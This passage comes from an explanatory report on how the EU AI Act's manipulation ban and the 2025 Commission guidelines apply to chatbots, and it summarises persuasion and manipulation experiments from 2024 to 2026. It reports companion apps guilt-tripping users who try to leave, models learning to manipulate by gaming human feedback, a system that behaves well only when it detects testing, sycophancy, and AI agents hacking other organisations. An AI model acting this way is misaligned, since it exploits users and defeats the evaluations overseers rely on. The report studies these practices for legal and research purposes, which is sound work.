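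The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban more broadly, as applying even if nobody intended to manipulate. The wording of Article 5 gives some support to this reading, because the AI system, not the company, "deploys" the technique. A court could therefore look for the purpose in the system's behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* judges intention by whether the system appears to plan. By that test, a model that behaves properly with most people and manipulates only the gullible might well count as intending to manipulate.

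Recital 29 doesn't settle the matter. Under it, a company need not intend the harm, but harm is a separate condition from the technique. Authorities also may not presume an intention to distort behaviour when the cause lies outside the system and beyond the company's control, meaning that the company could not reasonably have foreseen and mitigated it. The recital does not establish the reverse, that authorities may presume intention whenever the company could have foreseen the problem. Such a presumption would help in Case 3, because sycophancy is a known risk.

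Point (b) avoids the difficulty because it omits the word "purposefully". When the user is 15, an authority can argue that the system exploited the vulnerability of their age, and need not show that anybody chose a manipulative technique. The authority must still show that the system had the objective or effect of distorting the teenager's behaviour, and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

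### The duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine

The Act's other direct protection for chatbot users is Article 50, which was Article 52 in the Commission's draft. Providers, the companies that place an AI system on the market under their own name, must design any system that interacts with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the law firm Cobalt's summary *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that they kept the August date for the transparency duties. Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* reports one exception, a short delay to the separate duty to watermark AI-generated content.

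A disclosure rule deals directly with one kind of deception, the false belief that one is talking to a person. An inspector can often check compliance by opening the chatbot, without having to prove purpose, a changed decision or harm. Enforcing California's 2018 law, by contrast, means proving intent. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw another advantage in placing the duty on the provider, because authorities then don't have to unmask whoever is running a bot. The need to do so had been a common objection to laws of this kind.

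They also saw a practical problem. In 2021, people could already use OpenAI's GPT-3 to write Twitter posts, and it was unclear whether the model would have to end every text with "#bot". The answer is simpler for a finished product like ChatGPT, because OpenAI controls the page where the conversation takes place. The problem remains when someone copies a model's text and sends it under their own name.

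Disclosure is much weaker as a defence against manipulation. The users in the three test cases would learn nothing new from a notice. A provider could even argue that a companion app marketed as an AI friend needs no notice, since it is obviously an AI. Cohen argues that transparency, like other parts of the Commission's approach, is inadequate against hidden influence tailored to an individual. Nallur and colleagues cite the finding that a nudge works just as well when people can see it. That finding did not concern chatbots, but if revealing the tactic itself makes no difference, a notice that only identifies the machine is unlikely to achieve more. Recital 29 similarly accepts that people may be unable to resist a technique they are aware of.

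Article 50 also requires companies that use an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The duty therefore does not cover an assistant that learns from typed messages that a user is anxious and uses that knowledge to sell them something, as in Case 2.

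## What the EU ban means for a chatbot under the 2025 guidelines

The AI Act does not define manipulative techniques, deceptive techniques or significant harm, so a company cannot tell from Article 5 alone whether its chatbot breaks the ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) come closest to an official answer. The Commission approved them on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect, and its *AI Act* web page still refers companies to them. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also wants authorities to judge each case on its facts, so they could reach a different conclusion about a chatbot that closely resembles one of the examples in the guidelines.

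Paragraph 57 of the guidelines tells authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because breaches carry the highest fines in the Act. But in several places the Commission's own reading of the ban on manipulation is fairly generous to users.

### Four conditions and a causal link

Point (a) of Article 5, the ban on manipulation, has four conditions, and a practice must meet all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
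2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from the changed behaviour to the harm.

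Any chatbot on sale in the EU, including a general-purpose assistant, meets the first condition. The European Commission expects the provider of such an assistant to release it with built-in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation. The provider should also exclude prohibited uses in its contracts with business customers, who must not bypass the safeguards.

The following examples from the guidelines involve chatbots. Most illustrate a single condition of the ban, which applies only if the chatbot meets the other conditions too.

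| Chatbot in the example | What the Commission uses it to illustrate |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose chatbot that may manipulate or deceive users | The provider's duty to take precautions before release |
| A chatbot that presents false or misleading information | A possible deceptive technique, especially without a visible disclosure |
| A chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative | A deceptive technique, used for scams |
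| A chatbot designed to send hidden signals, or to exploit users' emotional dependency or vulnerabilities in advertisements | The objective of distorting behaviour |
| A well-being chatbot that leads users into unhealthy or dangerous habits | The effect of distorting behaviour, without intent |
| A chatbot that promotes self-harm, suicide or violence | Physical harm |
| A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent | Psychological harm |
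| A chatbot that offers fraudulent products | Financial harm |
| A therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products | Exploiting a disability |
| A chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremism | Exploiting a social or economic situation |
| A chatbot that incites disadvantaged people to violence | Significant harm to vulnerable users and to others |
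| A chatbot that targets vulnerable groups with misinformation or hate speech | Wider harm to society |
| A human-like companion that makes users more engaged without being likely to harm them seriously | Outside the ban |
| A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking | Outside the ban, because the benefits outweigh temporary discomfort |

### Three kinds of technique

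A subliminal technique influences people through something they do not consciously perceive, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. The European Commission also includes less obvious techniques, such as altering users' sense of time in a way that makes them impatient or dependent. A chatbot that only writes text has few ways to hide a signal, so manipulative and deceptive techniques matter more for this kind of chatbot.

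A technique is purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, or if it "objectively" aims to do so. Such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. For example, a system might use personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to an individual. Recital 29 describes influence that people notice but cannot resist, and the Commission applies this point to manipulative techniques in general. This makes it easier to argue that the point covers a pleading chatbot as well as virtual reality.

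A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Commission reads "purposefully" as applying only to "manipulative", so under this reading deception can break the ban even if it was not purposeful. A notice that the user is talking to AI reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts in a footnote that the chatbot might still break the ban.

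### Manipulation that a model learned in training

Paragraph 69 is probably the most important part of the guidelines for language models. The European Commission says there that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending them to. It says this can happen when the training data contains many instances of manipulation, or when the model learns to "game" human feedback by manipulating the people who give it. The model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate people in the second way.

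The Commission takes the same view of deception. One of its examples is a system that detects when someone is testing it, behaves well during the test, and then resumes its earlier behaviour. A company therefore cannot rely on a good test result if its model behaves differently with real users.

Paragraph 69 also makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". Such behaviour does not count as a purposefully manipulative technique, as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The Commission does not explain what makes behaviour incidental. Presumably the exception covers a model that pleads with a user once in a thousand conversations but not one that pleads because this has kept people online, and many cases fall between the two.

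In practice, such cases may well depend on the company's precautions. A company that tested its model for emotional pressure and trained it to stop would have a good defence, unlike one that never checked. Companies that avoid studying their own models would therefore lose much of the advantage that the narrower reading of "purposefully" would give them.

The Commission is similarly lenient about hallucinations, the false statements that a model produces by mistake. These may fall outside the ban if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards. The system must also be neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely. People ask general-purpose assistants about these subjects, so it is unclear how much this leniency helps their developers.

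### What counts as a distorted decision

The third condition requires a substantial effect on someone's ability to decide for themselves. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting one's own behaviour. The last requirement is quite demanding, because someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may know the app well without knowing how it affects their habits.

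The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. If an authority cannot show an objective, it can rely on the effect. The Commission treats a likely effect as enough, as in EU consumer law, although the wording of point (a) suggests that the effect must have occurred. An authority could then use scientific studies and data on how the system affects users, without proving that a particular person's decision was distorted. This reading is helpful, but it stretches the wording, and a court might reject it.

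The well-being chatbot shows how the Commission would apply this test. Its provider wants to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider can reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, the chatbot breaks the ban. The provider's good intentions do not matter if it took no appropriate measures to prevent the harm.

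The guidelines also partly solve a problem with consumer law, which judges a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer. Under the guidelines, authorities should normally consider the average member of the group that a system affects, but they may consider a specific individual when that does not work, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised.

### How much harm is significant

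Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether harm is significant, the European Commission tells authorities to look at:

- how severe it is
- the context, including whether the effects of several actions have accumulated
- how intense it is and how many people it affects
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

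Short-term and reversible effects may matter less, unless they happen frequently. Bruises and temporary discomfort are too minor.

The number of victims matters less than this list suggests, because the Commission adds that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A trivial loss for each of a million users would therefore probably not be enough, though such losses can count under American unfairness law.

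Two of the Commission's examples concern companion chatbots. The harmful chatbot uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. The permissible one is also human-like and increases engagement, but it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Many real products presumably fall between the two, and the Commission offers no measure of dependence for classifying them.

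Authorities must also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of personal events that the provider does not know about and that are unrelated to the chatbot. That defence is less convincing for a companion chatbot, because users tell it about such events.

### A closed list of vulnerabilities

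Under point (b), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, an authority does not have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique or appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm still apply.

The European Commission treats the Act's three sources of vulnerability (age, disability and a specific social or economic situation) as a closed list. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific situation. Loneliness does not count because anyone can be lonely, but the Commission says exploiting it may still fall under point (a).

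Disability includes long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder someone's participation in society. A severe anxiety disorder might therefore qualify, but a few weeks of anxiety would not.

Point (b) matters most for children. The Commission considers everyone under 18 a child and warns that children easily form attachments to AI systems. In one example, a system simulates human emotions in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it. This can cause anxiety, dependency and damage to social and emotional development. In another, a game uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to make children play compulsively, which leads to lack of sleep and other harms. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach where the evidence is uncertain, because a risk that is acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

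When both points could apply, authorities should use point (b) if the system targets people in one of the listed groups, and point (a) if the exploitation would work regardless of a person's particular vulnerabilities.

### Lawful persuasion and advertising

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open influence that gives people accurate, relevant information and leaves them free to choose, though it may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can make a difference, so a language-learning system, for example, may use subliminal techniques if its users understand this and freely agree.

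Recital 29's allowance for ordinary advertising also covers AI-personalised advertisements that do not use banned techniques. The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by comparing two systems that read customers' emotions. The persuasive system does so openly to give them better support. The manipulative one secretly infers when they are most likely to buy and offers them products at higher prices at that moment.

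A company that circumvents data protection and consumer law is more likely to be manipulating people than one that complies, so breaches of those laws can serve as evidence in a manipulation case.

### The three test cases under the guidelines

The companion chatbot in Case 1, which claims to be hurt whenever the user leaves, probably meets the condition on techniques. The guilt trips exploit a psychological weakness, and the user has trouble resisting them despite noticing them. Under paragraph 69, it does not matter whether staff wrote these replies or the model learned them. The replies come every night, so it would be hard to believe the company if it called them incidental.

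Distortion is plausible too, since the user keeps staying up later than they meant to. The company would answer that the user could see the time and had all the information they needed. An authority could respond that the user did not understand how the chatbot was affecting their behaviour, and that the Commission treats such understanding as part of an informed decision.

Case 1 is weakest on harm, because the user has no diagnosis and tiredness may look more like temporary discomfort than a serious effect on health. However, the European Commission mentions insomnia as a possible result of addictive design, and frequent effects can count even if each is brief. An authority would do better to investigate the whole product, because it only has to show that significant harm is reasonably likely. Evidence that some users lose months of sleep or withdraw from their friends could be enough.

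Case 2, in which an assistant uses a person's anxiety to sell them a health product, meets the middle two conditions most easily. It matches the Commission's examples of tailored messages that exploit an individual's vulnerabilities and of a chatbot that exploits them in advertisements. Everything the assistant said about the product is true, but this does not help the company. If the operator designed the assistant to use what people confide in this way, the authority can rely on that objective. Using health data without explicit consent would also weaken any claim that this was lawful persuasion.

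The outcome of Case 2 then depends largely on the product's price. Paying several months' income would probably be a significant financial harm, but paying €80 probably would not. A cheaper product might still cause significant harm if it led the user to give up a treatment that worked. If the user's anxiety amounts to a disability, point (b) applies as well, and the case closely resembles the example of the therapeutic chatbot that sells expensive medical products.

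The assistant in Case 3 learned to flatter its user because people approved of flattery, the kind of training effect that paragraph 69 describes. Still, a developer that tested for sycophancy before release would have a fair chance of using the exception for incidental behaviour. Distortion is hard to prove, because the authority would have to show that flattery, rather than convenience or good advice, led the user to hand over decisions about work, money and family.

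Even if the authority managed this, Case 3 would probably fail on harm. The Commission says the ban is meant to protect autonomy and well-being, but it does not list loss of autonomy as a type of harm. A user who stops making their own decisions, and is happy about it, has suffered no obvious physical, psychological or financial injury. The ban could apply only if, for example, the assistant's advice led them to lose their savings or damaged their health.

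The results change when the user is 15, especially in Case 1. Point (b) then applies, and the Commission mentions lost sleep as a harm to children. Its example of a system that fosters unhealthy attachment is also very similar to Case 1. In Case 2, a smaller sum could be significant. Case 3 remains difficult, but the authority could argue that relying on the assistant is impairing the teenager's cognitive and social development. The Commission counts such long-term effects as harm to a child.

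### Objections to the ban, and the case for a narrow reading

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po argue in a 2026 report on companion chatbots that Article 5 offers users limited protection. The researchers tested three products using profiles of vulnerable users. Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency. Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. Snapchat's My AI limited some features for young people, but the researchers still had concerns.

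The report criticises Article 5 for leaving unclear which companion practices count as manipulative, and for a requirement of significant harm that often excludes psychological harm. It recommends that the Act recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation even without physical harm, and that it set stricter duties for more immersive companions.

BEUC and the clinic's point about psychological harm goes too far as a description of the law. Recital 29 and the guidelines both count psychological harm, and neither requires a physical injury. The point is more convincing if they mean that authorities will struggle to prove such harm, which the Commission concedes is harder to measure than other kinds.

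Harm that builds up slowly is difficult to prove. The European Commission accepts that harm can accumulate, which partly answers Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who had objected that the draft law overlooked patterns of control. But an authority would need months of conversation records and some idea of how the user was doing beforehand. It would also have to account for other possible causes, since someone who becomes more isolated while using a companion chatbot might have become more isolated anyway.

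There is also some doubt about whether the ban covers chatbots that mislead people with accurate statements. A sycophantic assistant can do this by mentioning only the facts that favour the user's plan. The Commission defines deception to include misleading information, and cites the Court of Justice for the principle that accurate information can mislead a consumer if its presentation distorts their decision. But the Commission also describes accurate information as a feature of lawful persuasion, and a company whose chatbot never writes anything false would cite that passage in its defence.

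A developer's lawyers would probably challenge paragraph 69 as well, because it is debatable whether a program that predicts text does anything "purposefully". The Commission responds by asking what a technique objectively aims at, and it points out that the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives. This approach is reasonable and resembles the test that Franklin and colleagues use. But Parliament presumably added "purposefully" to exclude something. If any manipulation that a model learns can qualify, only the vague exception for incidental behaviour remains to exclude anything.

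The developer could add that a ban with such heavy fines should be read narrowly. This is a serious argument, because a company that risks losing 7% of its turnover should be able to find out in advance what it must not do, and "exploiting psychological vulnerabilities" could describe much ordinary advertising. The EU's consumer and data protection laws, which do not require significant harm, can also still be used against some of the conduct that a narrow ban would miss.

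Still, the argument for a narrow reading has limits. The Commission's other reason for it is that breaches of Article 5 interfere the most with other people's freedoms, but that seems more like a reason to read the ban broadly. Authorities also have to consider the circumstances when they set a fine, so they could treat an unintended breach leniently without declaring it lawful. And because the older laws barely cover Case 3, a narrow reading leaves the user in that case with almost no protection.

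EU legislators have since written a clearer test for a different ban. The July 2026 amendments, in the text published by the Council of the EU, prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Providers break this ban if generating such images is the system's intended purpose, or if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A similar test for manipulation would put the main idea of paragraph 69 into law, and nobody would have to decide whether a language model has purposes.

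### Fines, enforcers and cases so far

A company that breaks the ban on manipulation risks a fine of up to €35 million, or up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. The European Commission notes that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, but whether a harmed user can get compensation depends on other EU and national liability laws.

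When the Commission wrote the guidelines, national market surveillance authorities were responsible for enforcing the ban against companies. The July 2026 amendments moved supervision of many chatbots to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under the text from the Council of the EU, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. These include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The AI Office also supervises systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities generally still supervise companion apps that run on another company's model.

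The AI Office can inspect business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also order companies to preserve data, give it access to their AI systems and explain those systems. With these powers, it could detect a model that manipulates only a few of its users. If a company does not cooperate, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can accept a company's promises to change its conduct and make those promises binding.

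The procedure is still incomplete. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that the Commission published on 12 October 2026. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine. Under the draft, each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. That would help with slow harms, which may take years to investigate. The Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026).

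McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the AI Office is also adding 38 people and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. National enforcement has been slower. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report. Users of smaller companion apps may therefore have the weakest protection in practice.

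The AI Office's first known enforcement steps concern hacking by AI agents rather than manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked into other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. No manipulation case under Article 5 appears to have become public by early December 2026, 22 months after the ban took effect.

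## Experiments on persuasion, manipulation and dependence, 2024 to 2026

The first authority to open a manipulation case under the AI Act will probably need evidence that a chatbot changed people's decisions and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers now have strong evidence that chatbots can change opinions and purchases. They know much less about harm, partly because they cannot ethically inflict it in an experiment.

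### What one conversation can do

Much of the worry about manipulation concerns messages tailored to one person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms with either another person or GPT-4, a model now long outdated. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people.

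The paper also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*). The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07), so the experiment does not establish that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, also found little benefit from tailoring. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Giving a model the user's demographic details and political opinions added only about 0.4 points to its effect on a 100-point scale of agreement. Neither experiment tested what happens when a model uses a personal problem that someone has confided to it,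 as in Case 2, where an assistant uses a person's anxiety to sell them a health product.

The quantity of information mattered more. Models simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction. Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, and used it to choose among a small open model's draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

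The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts. A strict ban on deception might therefore remove many false claims without making chatbots much less persuasive.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested models that argued for a leading candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, conversations of about six minutes moved American participants by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, more than video advertisements usually do. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments from facts worked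 better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. Some of the models' factual claims were wrong, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

The strongest comparison with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested models against elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than that. When the researchers made a model write at human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared.

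Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with a neutral conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

These experiments are good evidence that the conversations changed people's decisions, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. They are weaker evidence that the conversations distorted those decisions, although probably no one can weigh the roughly 37 checkable claims that the unrestricted models made in a typical conversation. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

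The effects mostly faded. The models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and after about four and a half months the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. The experiments did not test for harm, and they cannot measure intention because the researchers told the models to persuade.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in an experiment have to discuss whatever the researchers choose, whereas at home they mostly ask AI assistants about other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this difference matters by building a general-purpose assistant and recruiting 3,160 American voters to use it.

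After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly changed the assistant's standing instructions for one group. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

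Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on the same question, the open conversation would have changed the vote by about 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have changed it by about one point, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

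The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app. This limited exposure was only part of the explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

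Users of the altered assistant also rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as other users. Political conversations are scarce on commercial assistants too. In an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

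This finding offers limited reassurance about one threat, that of a company quietly instructing its assistant to push a political view. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. A company that wants to sell something also has far more opportunities to influence users, because people often ask assistants what to buy.

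### Selling through a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came closest to testing Case 2. They built an online shop, secretly made a random fifth of its books "sponsored", and asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to receive. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models.

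The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
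| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The second and third groups differed only in the instruction to persuade, so roughly one participant in three chose a sponsored book because the chatbot pushed it. This is very close to what EU consumer law means by a changed transactional decision. The hidden version was less effective, but participants still chose sponsored books about 14 percentage points more often than with neutral placement.

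A warning and a label together reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit, but a disclosure rule alone would probably leave most of the influence in place. Results from political experiments are mixed. Voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the model would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views (Nature Asia, 2025). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which reading a general warning before talking to a persuasive model helped participants resist it. A warning about how chatbots persuade may work better than a label on a product.

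In the experiment, the chatbot changed shoppers' choices without causing them significant harm. When offered a dollar in place of the book, people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After learning about the sponsorship, about five percentage points fewer wanted to keep them. The experiment also lacked the most troubling feature of Case 2, because the models did not exploit anything painful that a customer had confided.

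### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) experimentally studied behavior close to the guilt trips in Case 1, where a companion chatbot says it will be hurt if the user leaves. The researchers first audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. The researchers then classified the replies.

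The researchers found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none in replies from Flourish, a well-being app, so a company can build a companion that lets people leave without manipulating them. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though its developers have trained models to keep conversations going, which suggests that training for engagement does not have to produce emotional manipulation.

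These percentages cover only conversations in which the user says goodbye, so they do not show that half of all PolyBuzz conversations end in a guilt trip. In three collections of real conversations, only 11% to 23% included a goodbye, though the share was higher in long ones.

The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 other people read a single reply from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

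| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something it still wants to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
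| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer than the neutral one. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or because the reply annoyed them enough to answer back, and many were being polite; enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to go, which is unusually direct evidence that people kept talking after they had decided to leave.

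The table suggests that customers may leave over pleading and role-played force, as a company might argue, but not over the hint, which was the most effective tactic and put nobody off. Competition between apps might therefore get rid of the first two tactics and leave the hint.

The main weakness of Case 1 is that the effect was small. People stayed about 26 seconds longer when the chatbot pleaded than when it gave a neutral goodbye. They had also met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, and guilt did not explain why they stayed. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel much guiltier, but De Freitas and colleagues did not test this. Their work shows that the technique exists and slightly changes behaviour, but not that it causes lost sleep or any other lasting harm. An outside audit also cannot reveal whether a company's staff wanted the chatbot to plead.

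### Models told to manipulate

Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model. A comparison group read information cards that were also one-sided.

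The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier fund. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. They told the other version only to pursue the goal, without deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, at least one of eight manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, even though the second had not been told to use them.

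Despite this difference, the two versions were often about equally good at changing beliefs and behaviour. Both usually beat the cards in the investment and policy tasks. In the supplement task, the version without explicit instructions to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success, and disparaging other groups with more. These last findings are correlations, so the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

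An inspector who finds many guilt appeals in a company's records cannot infer that they worked, and a model can change many decisions with few recognisable tactics. An authority that relies on a chatbot's effects would therefore need separate evidence of the technique and of the changed decisions.

Akbulut and colleagues explain that they could not test for significant harm because it would be wrong to cause it. Participants could lose at most a small bonus. Like Susser and colleagues, they regard manipulation as a harm even when it has no other bad effects. They did not study companionship or romance, where many complaints about chatbots arise.

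Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that anyone can run on a model, are cheaper than experiments on people. DarkBench (2025) tests for dark patterns such as sycophancy and attempts to retain the user. CoMPASS (2026) simulates a user who has become isolated and almost totally dependent over a long conversation, and tests whether the chatbot encourages this. The situations are deliberately extreme, so that people who disagree about ordinary companionship can still agree that encouragement would be wrong.

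A company can run such tests before release, so they are useful for judging whether it took reasonable precautions. But a benchmark measures only what the model writes. The effect of that text on someone's decision depends on the person reading it, and a simulated reader may react differently from a real one.

### Small biases that spread between people

All of this research concerns one person talking to one chatbot, but models also edit and explain what people write to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

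The researchers then modelled what happens when many people use such a tool. In their model, people repeatedly update their opinions by averaging their original view with the edited opinions they see from others. Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence between people is balanced. Then the long-run change in average opinion equals the average bias of a single round of edits multiplied by

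$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

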